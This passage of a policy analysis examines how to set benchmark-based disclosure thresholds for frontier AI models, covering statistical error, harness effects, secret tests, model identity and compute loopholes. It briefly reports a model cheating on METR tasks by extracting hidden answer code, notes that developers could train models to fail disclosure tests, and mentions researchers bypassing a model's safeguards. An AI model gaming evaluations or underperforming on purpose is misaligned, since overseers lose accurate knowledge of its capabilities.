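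A company may also have no single best model. Suppose one model scores 80 at finding security flaws and 50 at exploiting them, while another scores 70 and 65. Averaging would hide a model that was outstanding at one task and poor at the other. A safer rule would keep a separate record for each test and require disclosure when a model beats any record by the margin. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* works this way, since one score above the reference model's is normally enough to lose the exemption. The institute's proposal refers to a company's level "on the benchmarks" and doesn't specify how to combine the scores.

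### Why a relative threshold needs a floor

Some problems remain with any choice of reference model, because all four candidates compare a developer only with itself. This is why the small developer in the earlier example had to file a report for a score of 42.

The leader's second-best model can also go unreported. Suppose the leader has disclosed a model that scores 80 and has another that scores 78, while its nearest rival's best scores 70. Under the best-disclosed rule, the leader doesn't have to report the second model. That may be acceptable if the government's purpose is to prepare its defences, since it already knows about a stronger model. But the institute is also worried about theft. A thief who took the second model would have a better one than any rival company has, and officials can't ask how well the leader guards a model they don't know about.

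A company that has disclosed nothing has no reference score. Safe Superintelligence, with no released models, could be in this position. If a drafter treats the missing score as zero and sets a margin of 5, the company must report the first model that scores 5. If the drafter leaves the score undefined, the company may never have to report. The institute's wording has the same problem with a company's first model, because there is no other model to match.

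An absolute floor solves the first and last of these problems. It is a fixed score, F, below which no duty applies. The bar is then whichever is higher, the floor or the best disclosed score plus the margin:

disclose m if s(m) ≥ max(F, D + d)

For a company that has disclosed nothing, the bar is F. With a floor of 70 and a margin of 5, the small developer doesn't have to report its model that scored 42. Safe Superintelligence would have to report its first model to score 70, and the leader would next have to report a model that scored 85. The leader still wouldn't have to report its model that scored 78. To cover that model, the rule would need a second part, such as a one-line notice for every model above the floor, with full access only for models that reach the bar.

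METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, the template that lists the o1 score, also combines a floor with a relative test. Companies that are still behind the leaders run cheap benchmarks until a model reaches any one of several fixed scores. The template leaves these scores blank, but METR suggests setting them below the best scores of early 2024. The model that reaches one gets a much fuller evaluation. So does any later model trained with at least four times the effective compute (computing power, adjusted for better training methods) of the last model the company fully evaluated, and the company repeats the evaluation at least every six months. Because the company measures the increase from the last evaluated model, two successive doublings are enough to require a new evaluation. METR offers this as an illustration, so it doesn't show how such a policy works in practice.

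The main objection to a floor is that it goes out of date. Scores that were just below the best in early 2024 would exclude very few serious developers now. An outdated floor brings more companies under the rule, but this does less harm if the rule also has a relative part, because each company then has to report only when it improves on its own best disclosed model. The threshold for covered models under Executive Order 14409 is classified, so developers can't be expected to comply with it. Otherwise, it would be an obvious candidate for the floor.

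### Thresholds relative to the whole industry

A drafter could avoid setting a fixed score by comparing each model with other companies' models. The Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit funded by its member companies, does this in *Our mission*. For membership purposes, it counts a general-purpose model as frontier if it outperforms all others "that have been widely deployed for at least 12 months", even if the model itself hasn't been deployed.

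The score of the best model that was widely deployed a year ago could serve as a floor that rises automatically. If that score is 55, the leader's models at 80 and 78 and the rival's at 70 all count as frontier, but the small developer's at 42 doesn't. Safe Superintelligence would also have a model to be compared with.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposes that independent auditors with access to confidential information should examine frontier developers. It defines frontier AI as general-purpose models and systems no more than a year behind the state of the art on a broad set of benchmarks. The paper treats the inclusion of systems (a model together with the software around it) as the main difference from the Forum's definition. Another difference may matter more for undisclosed models. The Forum compares a model only with widely deployed ones,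 whereas "state of the art" could include models that companies have not released. Suppose that a year ago the best widely deployed model scored 55 and a company had an internal model that scored 60. A new model that scores 57 is frontier by the Forum's definition, but by the paper's definition it is more than a year behind, and so not frontier, if the internal model counts.

Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that definitions based on time have their own weakness, because the range of models they cover depends on how fast the best score rises. If it rises by 25 points in a year, every model within 25 points of the best is in scope, but if it rises by only 2 points, hardly any are, although the models are no less dangerous. General benchmarks can also miss a model trained on specialised data that is dangerous in one field and mediocre in the rest. Brundage and colleagues suggest adding separate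 thresholds for particular risks, any one of which would bring a model into scope.

They also concede that a threshold based on computing power is often easier to administer. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) examines a version of this threshold that moves with the largest model. In its example, a regulator notes the largest model at the start of a three-month period, and developers must then report any model trained during those months with at least a tenth as much computing power. In 2023 the largest was Google's Gemini Ultra, at about 5 × 10^25 floating-point operations (the basic calculations done in training), so the threshold would have been about 5 × 10^24.

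Such a threshold is attractive because it would keep the workload steady. Kumar and Manning forecast that developers would release about 14 to 16 models a year above it from 2025 to 2028. With a fixed threshold of 10^25 FLOP, their median forecast for the total rises from 23 models at the end of 2024 to 165 at the end of 2028, and the number added each year grows from about 22 to about 48.

Only the median forecast is steady, though. The 90% ranges for the moving threshold run from 6 or 7 models a year to as many as 35, and the actual counts from 2020 to 2023 were 7, 19, 16 and 11. The forecasts also cover only released models and use a database of notable ones. A rule for undisclosed models could produce a very different number of reports.

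The EU's AI Act puts an industry-relative test into binding law. It places extra duties on models with "high-impact capabilities", defined as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. In practice the test relies mostly on a fixed compute threshold, although the definition taken literally would cover only models level with the best. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the law presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has such capabilities. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting that threshold or learning that it will, and can argue that its model is not among the most advanced. If the Commission rejects the argument, the duties apply from the moment the model met the threshold, so a developer can't postpone them by appealing. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold,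 on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel.

### Who could check the comparison

A disclosure rule compares the new model's score with the reference model's. Whichever rule applies, the developer will usually be the first to know the new model's score. The rules differ in who can establish the reference model's score.

| Reference | Who could establish it |
|---|---|
| Developer's best released model | Anyone who can use the model, on a public benchmark; on a classified one, the agencies |
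| Developer's best model of any kind, or its most recent | The developer alone, unless officials or auditors can inspect its records |
| Developer's best disclosed model | The government, from its own files and tests |
| Best public model at least a year old (Frontier Model Forum) | Anyone, on public benchmarks |
| State of the art a year ago (Brundage and colleagues) | Auditors with access to every leading company, if internal models count |
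| Largest training run (Kumar and Manning) | A regulator that collects figures from every developer; outsiders can only estimate |
| Most advanced models (EU AI Act) | The European Commission |

Nobody currently enforces the Frontier Model Forum's definition as a legal test. The Forum is an industry body whose board consists of members' representatives. To join, companies must provide evidence that they have the expertise and resources to develop or deploy frontier models at scale, according to its *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025). A government could still adopt the definition, because the models used for comparison are public.

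The European Commission has the most freedom. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), from the law-firm blog Technology's Legal Edge, explains that the meaning of "the most advanced models" is deliberately broad because the standard is expected to change, and that the developer must supply evidence that its model falls short. This makes the test hard to game, but also hard for a developer to predict.

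A developer also has to be able to work out its own threshold, which it can't do if the reference is a rival's secret model or an unpublished training run. A regulator would then have to collect the figures and announce a number, as it could at the start of each period in Kumar and Manning's illustration. Even then, companies might infer from a sudden jump in the number that a rival had made a breakthrough. The best-disclosed rule avoids this, since the developer and the government already have the reference model's score and nobody else needs to see it.

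## Measuring whether a model has reached the bar

Even when the government already has the reference model's score, both that score and the new model's are estimates. A benchmark contains only a sample of the tasks a model could face, and a language model may solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. *evalci* (2026), which introduces a software library for analysing test results, points out that one model's scores on two runs can differ by more than the reported gap between two different models. Deciding whether a new model is "at or above" the reference model is therefore a statistical judgement, and the drafter has to decide how often it may be wrong.

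### An exact copy that scores lower

Suppose a model's true success rate is 60%, meaning that it would solve 60% of all the tasks the benchmark could have contained. Its score on a sample of them will usually miss that figure by a few points, and the standard error measures the typical miss. For tasks that a model either passes or fails, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula

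√(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the success rate and n is the number of tasks. At 60%, the standard error is about 3.5 points with 200 tasks and 1.5 with 1,000. About 95% of scores fall within two standard errors of the true rate, so on 200 tasks this model could easily score anything from 53 to 67.

Suppose the developer makes an exact copy of its best model, and officials test each model once. The copy will score lower about half the time, purely by chance. The words "at or above" are meant to cover trivially changed copies, but testing each model once would miss about half of them.

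A copy of the reference model is much less likely to reach the bar if the bar is the developer's highest score on file. If the developer has ten results from equally capable checkpoints or repeated tests, the copy's result is the eleventh. Each of the eleven is equally likely to be the highest, so the copy reaches the bar about one time in eleven. With 200 tasks, the highest of ten results is on average about 5 percentage points above the true success rate. Officials can avoid this by retesting the reference model whenever a new model arrives and using the new score as the bar.

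They would still need a tolerance. The standard error of the difference between two independent scores is √2 times that of one score, and 95% of results lie above a point 1.645 standard errors below the average. To catch 95% of exact copies, the tolerance must therefore be

1.645 × √2 × standard error of one score

which is about 8 points with 200 tasks and 3.6 with 1,000.

A tolerance also means that some weaker models will reach the bar. With 8 points of tolerance, a model whose true rate is 55% would reach the bar set by a 60% model about 73% of the time, and one at 52% would reach it about half the time. The unnecessary burden is small if the duty is to file a notice, but much larger if it is a month of government testing.

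A tolerance can also cancel out a margin. If the best disclosed score is 60 and the margin is 5 points, the bar is 65. A model whose true score is 65 will score below that bar about half the time. To catch 95% of such models with a 200-task test, officials would have to lower the bar to about 57, which is below the old model's score. With 1,000 tasks, they could set it at about 61.4.

All these figures assume the tasks are unrelated. A cyber benchmark might include several flaws from the same program, and a model that understands the program would probably find most of them. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was about three times what the simple formula gives. On another reading test, it was only 10% larger. With a threefold error, the tolerance of 8 points would have to be about 24.

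### Testing both models on the same tasks

Part of the error comes from the choice of tasks. If officials give two models different samples, one model may get the easier sample. Giving both models the same tasks reduces this error, because a hard sample then lowers both scores and has much less effect on the difference. If one model is an exact copy of the other, this part of the error disappears. The rest comes from variation in each model's answers, which officials can reduce by having the models attempt every task several times and averaging the results.

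Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, measured both kinds of error for more than 100,000 pairs of models. When both models attempted the same tasks once, the standard error of the difference was usually about the same as that of a single score, so the √2 in the formula drops out. Most of what remained came from variation in the answers. Applying this rule of thumb to the 60% model gives the following tolerances for catching 95% of exact copies:

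| Test | 200 tasks | 1,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Different tasks, one attempt at each | 8.1 | 3.6 |
| Same tasks, one attempt at each | 5.7 | 2.5 |
| Same tasks, average of ten attempts at each | 1.8 | 0.8 |

The last row is too optimistic for two models that really differ, because different tasks will be hard for each. Wang gives a more typical example from HumanEval, a set of 164 programming tasks. The smallest statistically significant difference was 11 points with different tasks and single attempts, 8 points with the same tasks, and 2 to 4 points with the same tasks and averaging. Wang's data all come from tests in which answers are marked for correctness, so the pattern may not hold for other kinds of test.

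Officials can also measure the error directly by testing the reference model against itself. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses such a "null test", comparing two samples of the same model, and fixes in advance how small a difference must be to count as none. Without a null test, an agency's published tolerance relies heavily on a formula, which may understate the error. The paper cites a finding by Messing that standard errors in typical evaluations are 40 to 60% too small. If that were true of a cyber benchmark, a tolerance calculated as 8 points should be between 13 and 20.

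### Combining several benchmarks

With several benchmarks, a rule can require a report when a model reaches any one bar, when it reaches all of them, or when its average reaches the reference model's average. Suppose there are five benchmarks with 200 tasks each, the reference model's true rate is 60% on all of them, and there is no tolerance. If the errors on the five are independent, the chances of having to report a model are:

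| Rule | Exact copy | Model 5 points worse on every benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Any one bar | 97% | 57% |
| All five bars | 3% | almost never |
| Average | 50% | 1% |

Requiring a model to reach the bar on all five benchmarks makes avoidance easy, as a similar requirement did in the 2022 chip rule. Requiring it to reach the bar on any one catches nearly every copy, but also catches more than half of the models that are clearly worse. Using the average score is the most accurate of the three methods at telling better models from worse ones, because errors on different benchmarks partly cancel.

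However, the tendency of an average to hide one outstanding result matters most when the skill is dangerous. In this invented example, a developer has specialised a new model at the expense of its general ability:

| Benchmark | Disclosed model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | 85 | 78 |
| Mathematics | 80 | 72 |
| Biology | 70 | 66 |
| Exploiting security flaws | 40 | 55 |
| Average | 68.75 | 67.75 |

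The average falls by a point, so the developer wouldn't have to report a model that is 15 points better at exploiting security flaws.

Real models also have uneven strengths. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's *AI in math* gives GPT-6 Astra a score of 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164. On Epoch's separate index for software engineering, Fable 5.1 leads 167 to 164. If one company had built both models and disclosed Astra first, a rule based on the general index wouldn't cover Fable 5.1, even though it is better at software engineering, the kind of work closest to cyber operations.

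The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report on how companies test for dangerous capabilities, warns that models can perform similarly on general tests while improving in narrow areas that matter for risk. It also says that a new kind of ability, such as using a computer, may need its own assessment even if the model does worse on the usual benchmarks. METR's template for developers behind the frontier includes general tests and separate ones for biological and chemical weapons, cyber offence and automated AI research.

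A drafter could get most of the benefit of both approaches by averaging benchmarks that measure the same skill and then requiring a report if a model reaches the bar for any one skill. Three tests of exploiting security flaws, for example, would count as one measurement with a smaller error. But with five skills, each test would have to be more precise, or the margin larger, to keep the overall rate of false alarms as low as with one.

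### Fixing the test conditions

The errors described so far come from chance, but changing the test's setup can move a score much further. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules a model has to work out for itself. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two best scores for the same model, 62.7% and 99.9%. The difference comes from the harness, the software that gives a model its tools, memory and instructions during a test.

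With ARC Prize's standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it saves. With the Provider Adapter, it also keeps its private reasoning between requests, and the software condenses long conversations instead of losing them. On the standard harness, Astra scored 35.2% with reasoning effort set to none, 17.5% at low and 62.7% at the maximum. On the Provider Adapter, it scored at least 96.7% at every setting.

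Astra's predecessor showed a similar effect. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness, which discarded the model's reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the record became too long. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and condensed the record, the score rose to 38.3%.

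Suppose a developer has 38.3% on file for its old model, from a different harness, and tests a successor with the official one. The successor could score 30%, more than twice what the old model would get with the official harness, and still appear worse. Published reports have already made the reverse error. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses. TNW's own coverage had made the same comparison.

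Both harnesses are reasonable choices. ARC Prize wants a common one so that models from different companies can be compared, while OpenAI wants tests to use the same settings as its products. A disclosure rule should compare the new model fairly with the reference model, but it should also account for what a model can do when its developer equips it well. Officials could test both models with both harnesses and count the new model as reaching the bar if it does so with either. They would also have to retest the reference model whenever a better harness became available, or they would credit the new model with gains that came from the harness.

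Cost limits how often a test can be repeated. One run of Astra at maximum effort on the standard harness cost about $26,000, so running two models ten times each at that price would cost about $520,000.

Scoring rules can matter as much as the harness. METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with its usual harness. In one case Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR's estimate depended on what it did with these attempts:

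- If they count as failures, the time horizon is about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours.
- If METR discards them, it is 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours.
- If they count as successes, it is over 270 hours.

If the bar were 50 hours, Sol would be below it under the first method and above it under the other two. METR does not consider any of the figures robust. It relied partly on other benchmarks to judge that Sol's abilities were not far beyond those of existing models.

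METR usually counts cheating as failure, which makes sense for a test meant to measure honest work but less sense for a cyber test, because breaking into the system that marks the answers may take the same skill that worries a security agency. Ideally, officials should fix the weakness in the marking system and repeat the task with both models. If they can't, a cautious rule would require a report when the model reaches the bar under any of the three methods.

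A rule should therefore hold at least these conditions constant for the new model and the reference model:

- **Tasks and answers.** Both models need the same version of the benchmark. The revision that Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes addressed errors in 42% of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, so scores from before and after it aren't comparable.
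- **Harness and tools.** When Epoch AI counted in October 2025 which FrontierMath problems AI systems had solved, ChatGPT Agent had solved 14 that no other system had. It was also the only one with a web search tool.
- **Reasoning effort and budget.** The rule should limit the number of tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes), the time or the money a model can use on each task. Epoch's limit for FrontierMath is a million tokens per problem.
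- **Number of attempts.** If difficulty varies as it does in Wang's rule of thumb, a model that solves 60% of tasks in one attempt will solve about 72% in at least one of two.
- **Refusals.** A model that declines to attack a computer may still be able to do it. Officials should test versions of both models with reduced safeguards, as METR did with Sol, or they may mistake better safety training for weaker ability.

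Even a careful list of test conditions will leave something out. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests three possible reasons why its scores for some models differed from OpenAI's: a more powerful harness, more computing power during the test, or a different subset of problems. Epoch couldn't tell which, because it hadn't taken part in OpenAI's tests. The simplest safeguard is for the same people to test both models at about the same time. The rules on independent checks should specify who those people are.

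### Replacing a benchmark that has become too easy

If the reference model solves every task, no model can score higher, so a rule that covers only models above it covers none. If the rule instead covers models "at or above" the reference, it includes every model that also solves every task, whether that model is a breakthrough or just a cheaper version of the old one. The standard error doesn't reveal this problem. For a true success rate of 99% on 200 tasks, it is only 0.7 percentage points, so a benchmark that no longer distinguishes between strong models looks very precise.

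Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, shows how quickly a benchmark can saturate. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports a record of 13% for GPT-5 Pro, one problem ahead of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a lead Epoch described as not statistically significant. GPT-5.4 Pro later scored 38%, and in September 2026 OpenAI reported 98% for Astra. That score corresponds to 40 of the 41 private problems in the corrected set, which also includes two public ones. Even a much more capable successor could solve at most one more private problem.

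Epoch had already announced another mathematics benchmark of unsolved problems posed by Paul Erdős. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five AI systems the same 68 problems and a budget of $300 for each. Astra solved two problems, or 3%.

A very hard benchmark leaves plenty of room for improvement, but it can be too hard to show whether a model has reached the bar. If the reference model scores zero, every model meets an "at or above" threshold, and if it scores 3%, one lucky solution can change the result by half. Officials need a benchmark on which the reference model gets a fair number of tasks right and a fair number wrong. A reference score between 20% and 80% would be a sensible starting point.

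They should also introduce the new benchmark before the old one stops working. For example, a rule could require them to have a replacement ready when the reference model reaches 80% on the old one. They would then score the reference model on the replacement, and for a few months a model would need a report if it reached the bar on either benchmark. Without this overlap, a developer might finish a model after the old benchmark had stopped being useful but before the new one had a bar.

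Harder benchmarks may also be less precise. Epoch thinks it is no longer possible to build a reasoning benchmark on which human experts outperform models while keeping the questions text-only, the tasks short and the grading easy. Longer tasks and difficult grading make testing more expensive, which encourages designers to use fewer tasks. Wang notes that leading benchmarks for AI agents often have fewer than 1,000 tasks and that one has fewer than 100. With 100 unrelated tasks and a success rate of 60%, the tolerance for an independent retest would be about 11 points.

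### Secret or public tests

A developer that knows the benchmark tasks can train a model to do well on them without making it better at anything else. Under a disclosure rule, it could also train a model to fail them. Keeping the tasks secret makes both harder, which is a good reason for the classified benchmarking in Executive Order 14409.

FrontierMath offers some evidence on how much a developer's access to benchmark problems affects its scores, because OpenAI funded the benchmark and can see part of it. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, OpenAI had 28 of the 48 private problems in the earlier version of Tier 4, along with their solutions, and Epoch withheld the other 20. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems OpenAI could see and 55% of those it couldn't. On the easier tiers, it solved 52% of the non-withheld problems and 42% of the withheld ones. Epoch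 found neither difference statistically significant. OpenAI's access didn't clearly help, but with so few problems, a moderate advantage could easily go undetected.

Secrecy also prevents a developer from checking where its model stands and from finding faults in the test. OpenAI discovered the effect of the ARC-AGI-3 harness because it could run the public games and read the official records of play. With a classified benchmark, it might have seen only a low score, or none. A company that doesn't want to disclose a model also has little reason to complain that a test makes the model look weak, so officials would have to look for such faults themselves.

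Officials don't have to keep everything secret, though. Epoch publishes its instructions to the model, the tools, the token limits and 12 of the 338 FrontierMath problems. ARC Prize publishes its testing software and offers 25 games for anyone to play. A security agency could release its testing software, its scoring rules and a practice set about as hard as the secret tasks. A developer would test each new model on the practice set and contact the agency if the result came within the tolerance of the bar. The agency would then run the secret tasks. The Frontier Model Forum describes a similar routine inside companies, which may run part of a benchmark first, then the rest if the score is close to a level of concern.

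With a relative threshold, a developer could estimate a new model's gain by running it and the reference model, which the developer also owns, on the same practice tasks. It wouldn't need to know either model's official score. It couldn't check a model against a fixed floor this way without knowing the floor and having a way to convert practice scores into official ones.

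## Deciding what counts as the same model

Any comparison between a new model and an old one assumes that somebody can tell them apart. Suppose a company discloses a model, trains it for another week, connects it to a web browser and gives it a new name. Officials could treat the result as the old model, which the company has already reported, or as a new one. The answer depends on what the duty attaches to:

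| The duty attaches to | Example | How a developer could escape it |
|---|---|---|
| A name | "Claude Mythos 5" | Give the model another name |
| A set of weights | One saved file | Train the model slightly further |
| A model family | Every version derived from those weights | Train a new model on the old one's answers |
| A complete system | The weights with their tools, instructions and safeguards | Change a tool, or report the parts separately |
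| A score | Any system that scores 80 | Test the system badly |

Almost any further training changes a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, so a duty tied to one exact set of weights covers only perfect copies. If the duty is tied to a complete system instead, it is hard to tell where the system begins and ends. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that inside a company one AI system may call on others, modify their code and launch new training runs.

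The America First Policy Institute's test is based on scores, so a developer couldn't get around it by renaming a model. But officials sometimes have to specify a particular model, for example to restrict who can use it or to decide whether an earlier report covers it. When the US government did this in June 2026, it identified the model by name.

### One model with two names

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They share one underlying model. Fable went to the general public with classifiers, separate AI systems that detect risky requests and pass them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Mythos was released without the cyber safeguards to a small group of cyber defenders. The launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, gives the safeguards as the reason for the two names in a footnote. More than 95% of Fable sessions involved no handover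 to Opus, and Anthropic considers Fable's performance in those sessions effectively the same as Mythos's.

Mythos and Fable would look completely different on a cyber benchmark. Anthropic claims that Mythos has the strongest cyber capabilities of any model, while in its own tests the classifiers kept Fable from making any progress on offensive tasks. Anthropic ran those tests in a mode that blocked risky requests. In ordinary use, Opus 4.8, an older model, would have answered them, so an official who tested Fable as a customer would have got a score that partly measured Opus 4.8.

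Even the names are unreliable. Anthropic also planned a version for biologists that had the cyber safeguards but not the biology ones, and called it Fable 5 in one part of the announcement and Mythos 5 in another.

### The June 2026 export controls

On 12 June, three days after the launch, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. His letter required a licence before any foreign person, inside or outside the United States, could access Mythos 5 or Fable 5, as Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) reported that day. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) confirmed the order and added that it applied to the company's own foreign employees but not to its other models. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality at short notice, so it cut off both models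 for everyone.

Lutnick's reason was the risk that military intelligence in China, Russia and other countries of concern would use the models, according to a copy of the letter described in The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The immediate cause was a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable's safeguards. A Fable user who fully bypasses the safeguards has Mythos, which is a good reason to cover both names.

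Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) disputes the extent of this bypass. The company found that weaker models could identify the same software flaws, and that every model it tested could reproduce the report's one demonstrated attack. Anthropic stood to benefit from that conclusion, although it also reported that government testers considered its safeguards extraordinarily strong.

The government lifted the controls in two steps. On 26 June, Lutnick lifted those on Mythos for a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's foreign employees. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* quotes his letter. The America First Policy Institute says this step also lifted the controls on Fable for trusted partners, but Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), based on a copy of the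 letter, reports that the restrictions on Fable did not change. Mythos, the version with fewer safeguards, therefore had looser controls than Fable for four days, presumably because officials knew who would be using it.

Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models on 30 June, according to a letter seen by Reuters and quoted in The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*. Anthropic confirmed this and restored Fable on 1 July.

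Anthropic's statements and several news reports establish that the order was issued, that it named two models, and that it was lifted in two steps. The claim that a successor fell outside the controls has much weaker support. The institute quotes a "reportedly leaked" version of the first letter, which applied to "Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Model and Claude Fable 5 Model". Bloomberg's copy, quoted in The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, contains the looser phrase "the Mythos or Fable models". That phrase might cover a later Mythos, or it might just be shorthand for the two models already named in the letter. Neither quotation would cover a successor with an unrelated name.

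It is also uncertain whether the successor existed at the time. *Anthropic's Mythos Successor Is Ready, But Washington Still Holds The Switch* traces the claim to Andrew Curran, who follows the AI industry and couldn't confirm the model's name or any plan to release it. The article dates the end of training to 21 June, nine days after the controls began. If that is right, Anthropic's foreign employees could have used the stronger model while the government barred them from the weaker one, but only for about five days, because the letter of 26 June let them use Mythos again. Anthropic had said at the launch that more capable models would arrive in the coming months, so the wording left a gap even if the rumour was false.

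A letter to the Commerce Department dated 18 June, published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), describes the action as concerning "a single AI model". Counting by weights would have given a different number. In Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, the law firm Mayer Brown notes that an earlier export rule covered model weights, and that controlling a model itself would be new. The firm suggests that the department could instead publish a control based on technical parameters once it knows which ones matter. Such a control would cover a successor whatever its name, and would also apply to other developers.

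Lutnick's last letter covered models further into the future than his first. He wrote that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on releases of "Mythos, Fable and future models". Anthropic describes its commitment as early access, before broad release, to models that "materially advance the capability frontier" in areas relevant to national security. The company would have to decide which advances are material, and the commitment might not cover a model that it never releases.

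### Changes that a compute threshold misses

A developer can also change the model itself. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) examines techniques that make a model more capable while using less training compute than a rule's writers would expect. It focuses on the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations and a US reporting threshold of 10^26 in an executive order that President Trump has since revoked. Its estimates are rough because they come from experiments designed for other purposes.

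Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, selected dataset. The EU adds up all the computing power used in training, while the US order left it unclear whether fine-tuning counted. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that fine-tuning improves a language model's performance by a statistically significant amount, about 2%, once it uses 14.4% as much compute as the original training. They recommend counting fine-tuning when it uses more than 15% as much.

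That threshold may be sensible for general ability, but it is too high for a specialised skill such as hacking. One of their own examples is Minerva, a model that Google fine-tuned on mathematics. The fine-tuning used less than a tenth of the original compute but considerably improved the model's performance on mathematical problems.

In distillation, a developer trains a new model to imitate an old one's answers. Pistillo and Villalobos suggest allowing for compute savings of up to about tenfold from this and similar ways of reusing a model. A new model trained with 2 × 10^24 operations might then match one trained with 2 × 10^25, while staying well below the EU's threshold. The distilled model would also have entirely new weights, so a family defined by shared weights wouldn't include it. Anthropic uses classifiers on Fable to detect outsiders attempting distillation, but its own staff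 could distil the model at any time.

A developer can also expand a trained model by adding more weights and continuing to train it. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that this saves 20% to 76% of the operations needed to train from scratch. At the top of that range, a model that would have needed 2 × 10^25 operations needs 4.8 × 10^24. Both the starting model and the finished one can then be below the threshold.

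Merging combines the weights of two or more models, for example by averaging them. It requires almost no training, so it adds very little to the compute that a threshold counts. Developers usually merge models that began with the same weights, so the merged model belongs to the same family as its parents. If the parents come from different families, the safest rule is to count the merged model in both.

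Tools and extra computing at run time can improve a model's performance without changing its weights. GPT-5.6 Sol's puzzle score tripled after OpenAI changed two settings in the surrounding software. Pistillo and Villalobos mention such software only as a subject for further research, but they estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times more computing at run time than the most efficient amount usually reduces the computing needed for training by a factor of about 100. A developer could therefore train a model with 2 × 10^23 operations and, within limits, get the performance of one trained with 2 × 10^25.

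The developer then pays the extra cost every time the model answers a question. This could be ruinous for a company with millions of customers, but affordable if only a few hundred researchers use the model. This route therefore makes most sense for undisclosed models.

A capability test can detect the results of all these changes, as long as officials test the model with the tools and computing power the developer's staff actually use. A compute threshold is still useful when the test is late or unreliable, but it should include corrections like those Pistillo and Villalobos suggest.

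### Who decides that a change is significant

Most rules cover only significant changes, so that developers don't have to write a new report each time an engineer adjusts a setting. California's frontier AI law, signed in September 2025, and New York's RAISE Act leave much of the decision about what is significant to the developer. A large developer must publish information about a "substantially modified" version of an existing model before deploying it, and its own safety framework explains how it decides which modifications are substantial. Kwon and Casper note that neither law defines which changes require updated disclosures between periodic reports.

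A developer can write criteria that suit its products, which is useful when the technology changes every few months, but it can also write them so loosely that almost nothing qualifies. Publishing the criteria lets outsiders compare them across companies, but outsiders can't see whether a company applies them to models that only its staff use.

The EU's code of practice ties the decision to safety instead. A developer has to update its report to the AI Office when it has reason to believe that its argument for why the model's risks are acceptable has been "materially undermined". A new tool or a newly discovered way round the safeguards could meet this test without any change to the weights, while a large but harmless change might not. As Kwon and Casper point out, though, the developer still decides what is material. The test also poses a problem for a disclosure rule, because the government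 might want to know when a model becomes much more capable even if its developer's safety argument remains sound.

Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company that modifies another company's model generally becomes responsible as the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. For an original trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, the threshold is 10^25 operations. A company can calculate this in advance, but distillation, tools and run-time computing can all add capability without much training compute. The guidelines are closer to a family rule for the original developer, because they treat everything it builds on one large initial training run as the same model.

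California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed and the governor vetoed in 2024, would have drawn another kind of line. It would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. Fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of over $10 million, would have created another covered model. Fine-tuning with less compute would have produced a "covered model derivative", a category that also included unmodified copies and copies combined with other software.

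This was good drafting, because the bill still covered a model from a developer that stayed below the line. An earlier version had also covered any model that could reasonably be expected to perform as well on common benchmarks as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024, which would have included an efficiently trained model that used less compute.

### How minor changes add up

All these definitions need a starting point from which to measure the change. Suppose a rule adopts the Commission's one-third line but compares each version only with the one immediately before it. A developer fine-tunes a model three times, each time using 30% of the compute spent so far:

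| Round | Compute added (original training = 100) | Share of the version before | Total added since the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 30% | 30% |
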